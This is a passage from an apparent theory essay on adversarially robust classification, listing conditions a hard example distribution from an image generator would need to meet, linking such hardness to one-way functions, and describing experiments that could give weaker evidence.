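A convincing example would use a distribution that researchers already study for other reasons, or one with a structure that they can measure in real data. An image generator could make the idea of a natural image precise enough for a theorem, because it defines an exact distribution that a computer can sample from. The example would also have to meet several conditions:

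- Gradient descent reaches high accuracy on clean and randomly perturbed inputs, without a separate signal that gives away the class.
- An efficient robust classifier exists, and a realistic number of examples determines it.
- Every efficient learner fails, including those that use clustering or linear algebra.
- The task stays hard when people provide more detailed labels or classify altered inputs.
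- The hardness already appears at the size of real inputs.

None of the examples so far meets all of these conditions. If a single adversary defeated every efficient learner on such a task, then by the converse theorem of Degwekar and colleagues, the image generator and the adversary could be used to build a one-way function. A proof would therefore need an assumption at least as strong as the existence of one-way functions, and a reduction that connects it to ordinary images.

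Experiments could provide weaker evidence. Suppose researchers used additional information to train a robust image classifier, and no known method could find an equally robust one from any number of ordinary labelled images. That would suggest World 4, although someone might still find a better algorithm.
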